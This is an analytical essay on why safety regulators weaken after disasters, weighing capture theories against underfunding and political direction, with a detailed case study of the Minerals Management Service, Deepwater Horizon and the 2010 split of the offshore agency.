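# How post-disaster safety regulators weaken over time, and whether AI oversight proposals plan for it

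## How a safety regulator can weaken after a disaster

A safety regulator is a public body that writes and enforces rules for a dangerous industry, such as offshore drilling, aviation or nuclear power. Governments often create or strengthen one after an accident shows that the existing rules are too weak. Over the following years, some of these regulators become less strict, less competent or less independent. "Decay" here means any of these changes, whatever the cause.

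After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US Department of the Interior split its offshore agency to put safety enforcement and seabed leasing in separate bureaus. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reported that the department had merged the two bureaus again in July 2026. Why would a reform that seemed necessary after a disaster seem unnecessary sixteen years later?

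The usual explanation for why a safety regulator weakens is regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use the term for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's. Recapture is the return of industry influence after a reform meant to end it. Regulators also weaken for other reasons, and much of the debate about failed regulators is over which cause was at work.

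### Four accounts of decline

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though the supervision was almost entirely nominal. He predicted that the older the commission got, "the more inclined it will be found to take the business and railroad view".

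The political scientist Marver Bernstein drew on that letter in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which has a chapter on what he called the life cycle of regulatory commissions. The cycle begins with gestation, the long campaign for a law. In its youth the commission is zealous but inexperienced, and it faces better-organised firms. By maturity the public and the legislature have lost interest, and the commission settles into routine and seeks good relations with the industry. In old age it mostly protects existing arrangements, until a scandal or emergency forces a change.

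Bernstein's account differs from the others in tying a regulator's decline to its age. If he is right, a regulator's age should be a good predictor of its strictness, whichever industry it oversees. But age does not weaken a regulator by itself, so the account needs some other cause. The Olney letter is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as Carpenter and Moss point out, it records what one interested observer expected of the commission, not what the commission did.

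The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit from the start. Firms want things that only a state can give them, above all the power to keep new rivals out. One of his examples is the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, Stigler found higher limits for four-wheel trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (trucks were little threat to long-haul freight) and where the roads were good. Those three variables accounted for about half of the variation between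 states.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though it has become the standard reference for the idea. His theory is an odd fit for safety regulators. Stigler predicts no decline, because he thinks regulation serves the industry from the start and expects firms to keep control of their regulator. He treats a safety rule that costs the whole industry money as an exception. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's model, later took a less absolute view. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he argues that drug-testing rules may do good on balance and still favour large firms, because small ones can hardly afford to comply.

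People usually fear that a safety regulator with friends in industry will soften its rules and inspect less. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and observe that most recent discussion of capture concerns it, whereas Bernstein and Stigler worried mainly about barriers to new competitors. So for safety regulators, Stigler's reasoning about which groups organise and which don't is probably more useful than his view of what organised groups ask for.

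A third account starts with the public. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public concern about a problem rises fast and then fades, solved or not. It has five stages:

1. The pre-problem stage, when the condition is already bad and some experts are alarmed but the public is not.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, when a dramatic event wakes the public and politicians promise a quick solution.
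3. Realising the cost of significant progress, including the fact that the arrangements behind the problem benefit a great many people.
4. Gradual decline of intense public interest, as people grow discouraged, threatened or bored and another issue takes its turn.
5. The post-problem stage, a long twilight with occasional returns of interest.

Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle, namely those that most people do not suffer from themselves, whose causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and that have no lasting excitement. Industrial accidents seem to fit well. They kill few people relative to the population, nearly everyone benefits from fuel and electricity, and the pictures of an oil spill stop once the well is sealed.

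If Downs is right, pressure on a regulator should ease as public attention fades, even if the industry lobbies no harder than before, and return after a new disaster. But he expected some of the change to last. Institutions created during the alarm, he wrote, "almost always persist", and problems that have been through the cycle keep a higher average level of attention than those the public has yet to discover.

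Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested a version of this cycle on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. They counted the agencies founded, abolished or replaced in each policy area by decade. Almost every area had at least one clear peak, after which activity fell, though not to its old level. In the five areas with markedly more activity after the peak decade than before it, the average difference was 66 percent. Governments also replaced agencies with new ones for the same purpose much more often than they left them alone. These findings support the shape of the cycle, but a count of reorganisations cannot show whether the surviving agencies were still strict.

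The public can also keep wanting a strict regulator long after it stops checking whether it has one. Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern* reviewed a decade of opinion polls and found that few people still named pollution among the biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had held up.

The last account, cultural capture, is the hardest to observe. James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's volume, uses the term to mean that regulators come to see problems as the industry does because they share its assumptions and vocabulary. Repeated contact with the industry is enough to start this process. According to Carpenter and Moss, a regulator captured this way has trouble conceiving of another approach and may not know that its thinking has changed. They expect cultural capture to weaken rules more often than it creates barriers to entry, because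 all firms can agree to argue for lower costs, while a barrier helps some firms and hurts others.

Kwak's account covers a case that the others leave out, in which a regulator gives in to the industry even though its staff are honest, well paid and have not been promised jobs. The influence would show in how officials frame questions. For instance, they might ask what a delay will cost the company before asking what the test is for, and they would sincerely defend their decision. A ban on taking industry jobs would not prevent this kind of influence, because it does not come from the promise of a job.

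### Why a few firms outlast millions of people

Stigler's and Downs's arguments fit together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a regulator requires an extra safety test on offshore wells. The test costs ten drilling firms $10 million a year each, or $100 million in all. It prevents accidents that would cost the public $300 million in an average year, so it is clearly worth having. Spread over a population of 100 million, that benefit is $3 a person each year.

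Suppose the ten firms split the cost of a $5 million campaign to get rid of the test, so that each pays $500,000, and the campaign has a one-in-five chance of success. Each firm can expect to save $2 million in the first year alone (a fifth of $10 million), four times what it put in. Each of the 100 million citizens on the other side has $3 at stake. Finding out that the test exists would take a citizen an evening, and one letter to a legislator would hardly change the odds, so each citizen sensibly does nothing.

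Right after a disaster, people get the information from the news without effort, and they act out of anger or fear rather than to save the $3. If 2 million of them are ready to vote based on offshore safety, a legislator who sides with the ten firms takes a real risk. Suppose that five years later only 20,000 are. The test still costs each firm $10 million and saves the public $300 million, but hardly anyone will now punish a legislator who lets the requirement be dropped.

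Stigler argued more generally that if a policy does a small injury to every voter outside a group, it is not worth their while to discover and fight it. ProMarket (2021) traces his reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that compact groups of producers organise more easily than scattered consumers. The numbers above do not account for possible disagreements among firms or for long-standing groups that represent the public. A firm that has already paid for its testing equipment, for example, might be glad to see a newcomer pay too. Understanding Society's *Why do regulatory organizations fail?*, an essay on the sociologist Charles Perrow, accepts that public interest usually wanes while corporate interest persists, but adds that groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists can keep up pressure for years after newspapers drop a subject.

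### What it takes to prove capture

If the regulator does drop the test, Carpenter and Moss would want an investigator to show three things before concluding that the ten firms had captured it. The first is what the public interest required, stated in a form that could be proved wrong. Here, that would be the estimate that the test saves $300 million and costs $100 million. The second is that policy moved away from that interest and toward the firms' interests. The third is that the firms sought this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

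Most accusations of regulatory capture show that the industry gained or had a motive, but not that it acted with intent. Carpenter and Moss accept neither gain nor motive as proof. They trace the habit partly to Stigler, who advised scholars to deduce a law's true purpose from its effects. They quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation shifts income from somebody to somebody else, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

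Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that their standard for diagnosing capture is high. The American case they find closest to meeting it is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the now abolished body that decided which airlines could enter the market. It had not admitted one new trunk airline between its creation in 1938 and the time of Stigler's article. Even in that case, they call proof that industry action caused the policy elusive. They concede that their standard may miss some real capture, but they defend it because they consider false diagnosis far more common at present. The standard also applies to cultural capture, so a change in the intellectual climate counts only if firms deliberately set out to produce it and the public was worse off. That seems right as a rule of evidence, but it means that the subtlest influence will almost never be provable.

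Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose the firms had instead persuaded the regulator to weaken the well test, so that it cost $60 million and prevented $150 million of harm. The net benefit would fall from $200 million to $90 million, but the public would still be better off than with no test. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. In strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and that people who treat it as strong capture are too quick to call for abolition.

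Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, objects to the word "capture" because, in her view, it ends discussion by condemning any close relationship between regulator and industry in advance. Her main example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, which lets airlines report their own safety problems in return for a waiver of sanctions. The programmes produced roughly 900,000 reports by one scholar's count, with information the agency could not have obtained in any other way, though a cynic would see airlines escaping punishment. Her example of a harmful relationship also comes from the FAA, whose staff let Southwest Airlines fly aircraft with known safety problems and warned the company of coming inspections. For Reiss, capture and collaboration differ only in degree, or in how things turned out. Carpenter and Moss's standard answers much of her objection,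 because their definition of capture excludes close relationships that serve the public. Her warning still applies to anyone who treats friendliness between inspectors and companies as proof of capture.

### Decay without capture

The regulator in the example might have dropped the well test for reasons unrelated to the ten firms. It might have lost half its inspectors to budget cuts and have nobody left to read the results. In *Old and New Capture*, the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro calls something close to this "new capture". Under old capture, regulators end up working for the industry, perhaps because they came from it or hope to be hired by it. Under new capture, they want to serve the public but cannot, because successive Congresses, presidents and courts have kept adding procedural requirements while budgets shrank. He says an agency needs four to eight years or longer to make a significant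 new rule.

Shapiro separates the two because they need different remedies. Conflict-of-interest rules don't help an agency that is short of money. But "new capture" is a confusing label, and "underfunding" would be plainer. Shapiro names Congress as a main culprit, and Carpenter and Moss's definition would not count the result as capture unless someone showed that companies lobbied for the cuts.

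New technology can have much the same effect when a regulator's staff don't understand it. Suppose the ten firms start to use equipment that no one at the agency has worked with. The inspectors can no longer tell whether the old test measures anything, so they take the word of the firms' engineers. From outside, this is hard to distinguish from cultural capture, because in both cases the regulator repeats what the industry says. But here the inspectors know they lack the expertise, and hiring a few good engineers might fix the problem. As Reiss says, industry usually has information that nobody else has, so some dependence is normal even in a healthy agency. It becomes capture when companies use that dependence to push policy their way.

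A regulator can also weaken because elected politicians openly direct it to. A president may campaign on more drilling, win the election and order the regulator to drop a safety test. Firms gain from this and may well have supported it, but Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation voters have approved is less likely to be capture than deregulation an agency starts by itself. The 2026 offshore merger shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change is capture. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* cites duplicated management and the administration's "energy dominance" priorities as reasons for the merger. An energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026) attributed it to a long-discussed wish for efficiency and said that oil industry pressure was not behind it. Neither source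 is neutral, so their explanations are weak evidence against capture, but the fact that the merger reversed a reform does not prove capture either.

In real agencies, these causes occur together. According to Understanding Society, Perrow criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, for capture by plant owners, dependence on a few legislators, politically beholden commissioners and too few inspectors. One cause can also worsen another. An agency short of inspectors relies more on company engineers, and an industry that dislikes inspections can lobby to cut the agency's budget.

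The offshore regulator, the FAA and the NRC are natural cases to study because each has failed, or been accused of failing, in ways that investigators documented at length. Cases chosen for their failures can show how decay happens but not how often, since regulators that stay strict for decades are rarely the subject of an official inquiry. Carpenter and Moss's volume covers a wider range of agencies, from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation, and finds capture far from complete in each. Failures alone are also a poor guide to causes. Even if all three regulators had hired heavily from industry, that would prove little until someone checked how many sound regulators had done the same.

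## The Minerals Management Service before Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) regulated offshore drilling in US federal waters from 1982 to 2010. It was part of the Department of the Interior and had about 1,600 employees. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected royalties from them. On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out off Louisiana, beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. Two months later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, abolished MMS.

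Many observers thought the oil industry had captured MMS, and some of the agency's staff had taken gifts from oil companies. In *Captured by Disaster*, Carrigan (2014) asks how far the industry had captured MMS and how much that contributed to the spill. He thinks most of those observers skipped both questions.

### Santa Barbara and the royalty scandal

The safety rules that MMS inherited go back to January 1969, when a Union Oil well in the Santa Barbara Channel blew out. It leaked for 11 days, released about 80,000 barrels and blackened some 30 miles of California beaches, according to *A Brief History of Offshore Oil Drilling*, a staff paper of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. Ten days after the blowout, the interior secretary halted drilling and production in California waters. By late summer his department had issued its first new offshore regulations in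 fifteen years, in which it claimed for the first time the power to refuse leases where the environmental risk was too high. Since Congress amended it in 1978, the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act has required the government to inspect every offshore facility once a year and also make unannounced visits.

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter called for more offshore drilling, though with environmental safeguards. Worry about imported oil replaced alarm about spills, roughly as Downs's cycle predicts, but the new rules stayed in force.

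MMS came out of a royalty scandal. In January 1982 a commission led by David Linowes, a professor and accountant, reported that the government was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in royalties because the Interior Department largely trusted oil companies to calculate what they owed. Within days Interior Secretary James Watt created MMS to collect the money properly. The new agency took over both royalty collection and safety inspection from the US Geological Survey, and added offshore leasing a few months later.

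MMS therefore only partly fits the pattern of a post-disaster regulator. It inherited rules and an inspection staff that had been strengthened after a disaster, but its founders wanted better bookkeeping. In safety, at least, it never went through the zealous early period that Bernstein described.

### The move into deep water

Watt also opened far more of the seabed to drilling. His 1982 leasing plan projected $40 billion to $80 billion in federal income, and one sale in the central Gulf brought in a record $4.5 billion. Meanwhile, oil companies were learning to drill in water more than 1,000 feet deep. A good well in the shallow Gulf produced a few thousand barrels a day, while deepwater wells commonly produced more than 10,000. By the end of the 1990s, deepwater fields produced more oil than shallow ones, and five years later they produced twice as much.

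The same properties made accidents worse. A well that flows faster spills oil faster, and divers cannot reach a wellhead under a mile of water. The Macondo well lay beneath about 5,000 feet of water and extended another 13,000 feet into the rock. The National Commission concluded that spending on safety and containment had not kept pace with the move to such depths, and that both the government and the industry had become complacent.

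### How oversight fell behind

The commissioners put much of the blame on the decision to combine revenue and safety in one agency. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported their judgement that MMS had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation. Most of the money went to the Treasury, so the incentive was mainly political. Congress and the White House counted on the income from leases, and a director who delayed a lease sale would probably be criticized sooner than one who neglected inspections.

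A 1995 royalty waiver weakens that argument. To encourage companies to drill, Congress waived royalties on new deepwater leases up to a set volume of oil. A government interested only in revenue probably wouldn't have done this, although the waiver's supporters could hope for more income later. Politicians evidently wanted the oil too, and would still have wanted it if a separate agency had collected the royalties.

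MMS was also short of money for oversight. According to chapter 3 of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Final Report* (2011), the agency's budget reached its lowest point in 1996, just as deepwater development was taking off. *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (Lewis, Kendall and Suh, 2010), a review by three senior Interior officials, cites a consultancy's finding that staffing had fallen by 36 percent since 1983 while leasing had tripled. The consultancy also put the growth in oil production since 1982 at 185 percent. That is hard to reconcile with the commission staff's figures, which show offshore output roughly doubling between 1980 and 2002 and then falling. But even flat production would have needed more oversight as it moved into deeper water.

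In the New Orleans district, applications to modify a drilling permit rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, and the number of engineers did not keep up. Engineers told the reviewers that some companies called one district office after another until one approved their request. During the drilling suspension that followed the spill, one operator asked a district for a special exemption, was told it would have to wait, and got approval from a different district, but was eventually told not to drill.

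In 2010 the Minerals Management Service had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf region, or one for every 54. The Pacific region had five for 23 facilities, or about one for every five. Many Gulf platforms are small and have no crew, so these ratios overstate the difference in coverage, but platform size and crewing can hardly explain all of a tenfold gap.

The gap already existed in 1985, when GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found that inspectors made 38.4 inspections per production facility in the Pacific region and 1.4 in the Gulf. They also cited about three times as many violations per production inspection in the Gulf. MMS officials said this was because inspectors were on Pacific platforms more often. If they were right, inspections reduced violations, and the region with most of the drilling had been getting too few of them since the agency's first years. The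 1969 spill happened in the Pacific region, so the heavier inspection there may be an example of what Downs expected, an arrangement made in a time of alarm that continued after the alarm faded. But a small region with few platforms is also easier to cover.

Inspection in the Gulf declined somewhat from this low start. An MMS web page from the mid-1990s, *Enforcement Measures*, lists 68 inspectors for the region, who made about 9,200 inspections of all kinds in fiscal year 1994. By 2010 the number of inspectors had fallen by nearly a fifth. A 1990 National Academies review had already found that MMS met the terms of the law but made fewer unannounced inspections in the Gulf than it had planned, because it lacked the staff. By 2010 unannounced inspections were rare, and 90 percent of the inspectors who answered a survey saw a critical need for more of them. Coast Guard security rules required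 24 hours' notice at some facilities. At the others, under a 2007 regional directive, inspectors had to call 20 minutes before arriving and again five minutes before. The previous directive had required only the five-minute call.

MMS trained its inspectors poorly compared with the Bureau of Land Management, another Interior Department agency, whose oil and gas inspectors took more than a year of classes and fieldwork and then had to pass an exam. MMS had no certification for inspectors. New inspectors learned from more experienced ones for as long as each office thought necessary, and almost half of those surveyed thought they had not had enough training. Some relied on company representatives to explain the technology on a platform. MMS also tended to hire people who already knew the equipment, usually from the oil industry. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a proper training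 programme for beginners, though a critic could see it as a sign of regulatory capture.

The shortage of knowledge went beyond the inspectors. Bob Graham, co-chair of the National Commission, said the regulators had been "consistently outmatched" (KUNC, *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched*, 2011). During the spill, senior Interior officials asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over containing the well. Both said they would hire a major oil company (Oil & Gas Journal, *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill*).

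An agency in this position tends to adopt rules written by others. Two weeks after the blowout, MMS completed a regulation on controlling pressure in deepwater wells. Eilperin and Higham (2010) reported in *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure* that the text came from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, as had the text of dozens of earlier regulations. There is a reasonable case for the practice, since the industry's engineers knew the most about the equipment and many kinds of government agencies adopt private technical standards. The commissioners objected that API also lobbied for the industry, and so had a reason to write standards its members could meet cheaply and to resist stricter ones.

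MMS had no rules at all on some subjects. Before leaving a well, a crew can run a negative-pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas flows in. None should if the cement at the bottom is sound. The Macondo crew ran the test but misread the result, and this mistake contributed heavily to the blowout. *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), an extract posted online, states that MMS had never required the test or specified how to do it. MMS also had no detailed rules for testing cement.

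### Two rules that waited for a disaster

In 1991 MMS asked for comments on whether to require every offshore operator to run a safety management programme. The company would have to identify the hazards of each facility, write procedures for dangerous work, and review the risks whenever it changed equipment or staff. An inspector with a checklist can find a broken valve, but learns little about whether the company would have found it by itself. The idea of requiring these programmes came partly from the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 workers on a platform in the British North Sea.

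The American Petroleum Institute published its own recommended version of the safety programme in 1993, and MMS let companies follow it voluntarily for as long as the agency existed. In June 2009 MMS proposed to make four parts of the programme compulsory. That September BP wrote to oppose the proposal, arguing that it was too prescriptive and that the voluntary programmes had been very successful. The rule was still pending when BP's well blew out seven months later. According to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which later took over the safety work, the government issued the compulsory version in October 2010. That was six months after the blowout and nineteen years after the idea was first raised. The National Commission found that industry and sceptical political appointees at the agency had by turns delayed and blocked a compulsory programme.

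The history of the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well, is less one-sided. Its last resort is a pair of blades, called blind shear rams, that should cut through the drill pipe and seal the hole. Cutting is harder in deep water, where the pressure is higher and drillers use stronger pipe. In 2002 a consultancy, West Engineering Services, examined the rams of 14 new rigs for MMS. The operators of only seven had tested whether the rams would cut the pipe. Five of the seven succeeded in the workshop, but the success rate fell to three out of six when West accounted for conditions in the planned drilling.

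MMS responded by requiring companies, from 2003, to submit information showing that their rams could cut the pipe in use at the highest pressure they expected at the surface. But the MMS engineer who approved BP's application to drill Macondo told investigators in May 2010 that he had not looked for that information. In a further study in 2004, a consultant reported that the preventers might fail in deep water, but MMS required no changes, according to The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010). MMS had already loosened routine checks in 1998, when it let companies pressure-test the preventers every 14 days instead of every seven.

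Five weeks after the blowout, Interior's *Increased Safety Measures Report* called for immediate recertification of every blowout preventer on the seabed. A filing in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, a lawsuit over the suspension of deepwater drilling, lists four studies done for MMS before the disaster among the material behind the report's recommendations. MMS had known about the weakness in the preventers' rams for eight years and had accepted the companies' own assurances that they would work. The drilling rule of October 2010, which BSEE (2012) later finalized, required an independent engineer to confirm this.

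### What the Inspector General found

Accounts of MMS often conflate two scandals. The one that made the agency notorious came out in September 2008, when Interior's inspector general, Earl Devaney, reported on the royalty-in-kind programme, through which MMS took part of its royalties as oil and gas and then sold them. Devaney found that 19 employees, about a third of the programme's staff, had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies between 2002 and 2006, two of them on at least 135 occasions. He also reported drug use and sexual relationships with company employees. Carrigan remarks that such conduct goes beyond what is usual even for captured agencies.

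But these employees worked near Denver selling oil, and did not write drilling rules or inspect rigs. Their conduct might have cost taxpayers money, and it suggests that MMS's managers were not watching closely, but it is very weak evidence about why a well blew out in the Gulf. Interior had begun to close the programme before the spill.

A May 2010 report by the acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, found that safety inspectors at the district office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals, hunting and fishing trips, and tickets to sporting events from companies whose platforms they inspected. Most of the gifts dated from before 2007, when MMS dismissed a senior supervisor in New Orleans for taking gifts. One inspector inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there, and reported no violations. Kendall's staff also investigated a claim that company employees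 had filled in inspection forms in pencil for inspectors to trace over in ink. They checked 556 files and could not establish that anyone had falsified one. The New Orleans district, not Lake Charles, oversaw the Macondo well.

Kendall noted that many regulators and industry employees had known each other since childhood. Elizabeth Birnbaum, who ran MMS in the year before the spill, made a similar point in remarks reported by the Ecological Society of America. She thought the agency's trouble might stem from regulators living in the same communities as the people they regulated, and she suggested moving inspectors around. One inspector arrived at a platform and found that the operator had flown in the inspector's brother, who worked for the company elsewhere, to act as compliance officer for the day. The inspector refused to continue until the company sent someone else.

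Everyday pressure from companies may have mattered more than gifts. Most of the inspectors interviewed by the Interior reviewers said people on the platforms often urged them to report fewer violations, with remarks such as "there goes my bonus". One new inspector wrote up several violations on his first day, and the company had complained that he was rude before he got back to the office. Companies could also ask the district manager to cancel a violation, and an inspector who disagreed had nowhere to appeal. In 2009, inspectors worked alone on 41 percent of inspections. These findings are the best evidence for something like Kwak's cultural capture, but they also show its limits, because the inspectors recognised the pressure, resented it and asked for help.

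### How strong is the case for capture?

At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2010, committee chairman Edolphus Towns said that MMS had essentially allowed the oil industry to police itself. The National Commission's official inquiry, which people often cite as proof of regulatory capture, also criticized the agency harshly, but it said responsibility was "best not assigned to MMS alone". It said that industry, members of Congress and several administrations had each resisted or failed to support tighter rules and the money, staff and training to enforce them.

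Carrigan goes further, arguing that two popular explanations of MMS's failure, its conflicting missions and its cooperative attitude to the industry, are too simple in their usual form. In his account, MMS did have competing tasks, but it gave priority to those that politicians of both parties cared about, which were producing oil and collecting the money owed for it. Much of the record supports him. Presidents from Nixon to George W. Bush promoted offshore drilling, and Obama announced plans to open new areas three weeks before the blowout. Even the agency's critics focused mostly on revenue. In *Examination of The Department of the Interior's Oversight of Offshore Oil Drilling*, Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress about reports the group had published since 1995, most of which dealt with lost royalties. The staff cuts also have a more general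 explanation, since President Clinton ordered the removal of 100,000 positions across the federal government in 1993.

But the consensus was only for drilling in the Gulf, since Congress repeatedly barred new drilling off California, Florida, New Jersey and Massachusetts. Supporting drilling also did not mean supporting drilling without checks. Carrigan's argument therefore explains why MMS leased so much seabed and approved so many wells better than it explains why a safety programme stayed voluntary for nineteen years.

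Tyler Priest, a historian who has written about Shell's offshore business, described a different kind of failure, in which MMS had accepted a plan to "explore first and ask questions later, but then stop asking". An agency can stop asking questions out of habit, without being corrupted, especially after four decades without a large spill in its waters. His account is close to the commission's finding of complacency, but it leaves open whether the industry encouraged the habit.

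Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof starts by establishing what the public interest required, which is easier here than in most cases. If a spill like Macondo costs $40 billion and happens once in 40 years, the average cost is $1 billion a year, and a rule that reduced the risk by a tenth would be worth $100 million a year. Officials before 2010 could not have known how much a spill would cost, but they knew that the Ixtoc I well had blown out in the Mexican part of the Gulf in 1979, taken nine months to cap and released an estimated 3.5 million barrels.

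The evidence that the industry pushed policy away from the public interest is strongest for the safety management rule. MMS considered a requirement, settled for the voluntary scheme that the industry preferred, and met written opposition from the industry when it tried again. The industry's intent and actions are both on record, and it is reasonable to think they caused an appreciable part of the delay, though political appointees share the responsibility. The evidence is weaker for the blowout preventers. MMS tightened the rule in 2003 and then failed to apply it, which looks more like the result of an overworked permit office than a favour to BP. The evidence is weakest for the budget cuts, unless someone shows that oil companies lobbied for them.

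If any of this was capture, it was weak capture, since an agency that carried out thousands of inspections a year was probably much better for the public than none. The inspectors in the Interior review were also asking for more training and more surprise visits. Salazar's main reform, separating revenue, leasing and safety into different bodies, addressed the conflicting missions that the commissioners had stressed. It could not by itself supply the engineers, or stop the next safety bureau from depending on the companies for its knowledge of deepwater drilling.

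## The offshore regulator after 2010

Salazar broke up MMS by secretary's order in May 2010, while the Macondo well was still leaking. He did not need a vote in Congress, and a later secretary could reverse the order the same way.

The order divided the agency's work among three bodies. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) leased the seabed, estimated how much oil lay under it and reviewed environmental effects. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) wrote and enforced the safety rules. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue collected the royalties. Salazar separated the revenue office to protect inspectors from pressure to bring in royalties, and split BSEE from BOEM to protect them from pressure to sell leases.

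The revenue office opened in October 2010. The other two stayed together in an interim bureau until 2011 because their work was hard to separate. Carrigan points out in *Reform in Real Time* that the case for separating them was new. Before the spill, members of Congress had introduced several bills to reorganise MMS, mostly to improve royalty collection. None would have split the agency, and one would have added to it the staff who managed oil and gas on federal land.

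### How long the attention lasted

Carrigan measured attention to offshore drilling in newspapers, opinion polls and congressional hearings. All three rose sharply in 2010 and then fell back.

| Measure | Before the spill | During 2010 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* and *Washington Post* articles mentioning offshore oil or gas | 20 in March 2010 | More than 200 in May | Near the long-run level by August 2010 |
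| Gallup: should energy production or the environment come first? | Energy ahead by 7 points (March 2010) | Environment ahead by 16 points (May) | Energy ahead by 9 points (March 2011) |
| Hearings on offshore regulation at which the agency testified | 1 from 1996 to 2009 | 13 | 7 in 2011, 3 in 2012 |

The nine-point lead for energy in March 2011 was the largest since Gallup began asking the question in 2001. Gallup also asked whether economic growth or the environment should come first, and the result was similar. Growth led by 15 points just before the spill and 18 points a year later.

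These figures fit Downs's cycle well, and they show that the spill did not change the public's general priorities for long. But neither Gallup question was about offshore drilling, so the answers are not evidence that anyone wanted weaker inspection. Someone could put energy production first and still want an inspector to check every blowout preventer.

The Obama administration's leasing policy moved in the same direction as the polls. In December 2010 Salazar ruled out new leases in the eastern Gulf and off much of the Atlantic coast until 2017. By January 2012 Obama was promising to open more than 75 percent of the country's potential offshore oil and gas resources, and a lease sale in the central Gulf that June drew $1.7 billion in high bids.

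Congress gave the regulator $29 million in emergency funding soon after the blowout. In July 2010 the House passed a bill that would have written a version of the split into law. But Carrigan's list of reforms that took effect by May 2013 contains no act of Congress, only orders and rules from the Interior Department and new bodies that the department or the industry set up.

A secretary can reorganise a department by signing an order, but to change a safety rule the agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. In 2010 a federal court struck down MMS's first post-spill safety directive because the agency had skipped those steps. By then the department had put much of the directive's content into a proper rule. The procedure slows down new rules but also makes them harder for later officials to change, a protection that the split between BOEM and BSEE never had.

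### What the split changed

Carrigan thinks the break-up was largely symbolic. The royalty staff already worked in Colorado, far from the offshore staff near the Gulf, so giving them a separate office mostly changed their name. BOEM and BSEE kept the same computer system and stayed in the same New Orleans office. A task force listed 49 points at which the two agencies depended on each other. One senior official told GAO in 2012 that the split would not "put up a wall" and that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle a problem.

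Carrigan doesn't regard this as a failure. He argues that public alarm after a disaster is often temporary, and that a symbolic reform satisfies it without locking in policies that people will not want a few years later. His argument assumes that the public's long-run preferences are the right measure of policy. Those preferences had formed over four decades without a large spill in federal waters. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". If people underestimated the danger before 2010, the fact that they returned to their earlier opinions by 2011 is not good evidence that the earlier policy was right.

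The GAO interviews also took place within months of the split, too early to show its later effects. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, describes one such effect in the E&E News article *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge*. Once BSEE was a separate bureau, a safety official automatically attended the regular meetings between Interior's political leaders and the heads of its agencies. Before that, offshore safety had mostly come up after an accident. The split therefore meant that safety was regularly represented at the top of the department, even if it changed little about how the two staffs worked together.

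In 2023 the department extended the separation to offshore wind by moving responsibility for wind farm safety from BOEM to BSEE, according to Schuler (2026), *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*.

### The well control rule

BSEE issued its main rule on well control (keeping oil and gas from escaping up the well) in April 2016, six years after Macondo. The rule consolidated scattered requirements, tightened the standards for blowout preventers and well design, and covered real-time well monitoring. *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, a timeline kept by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), tracks the rule's later history.

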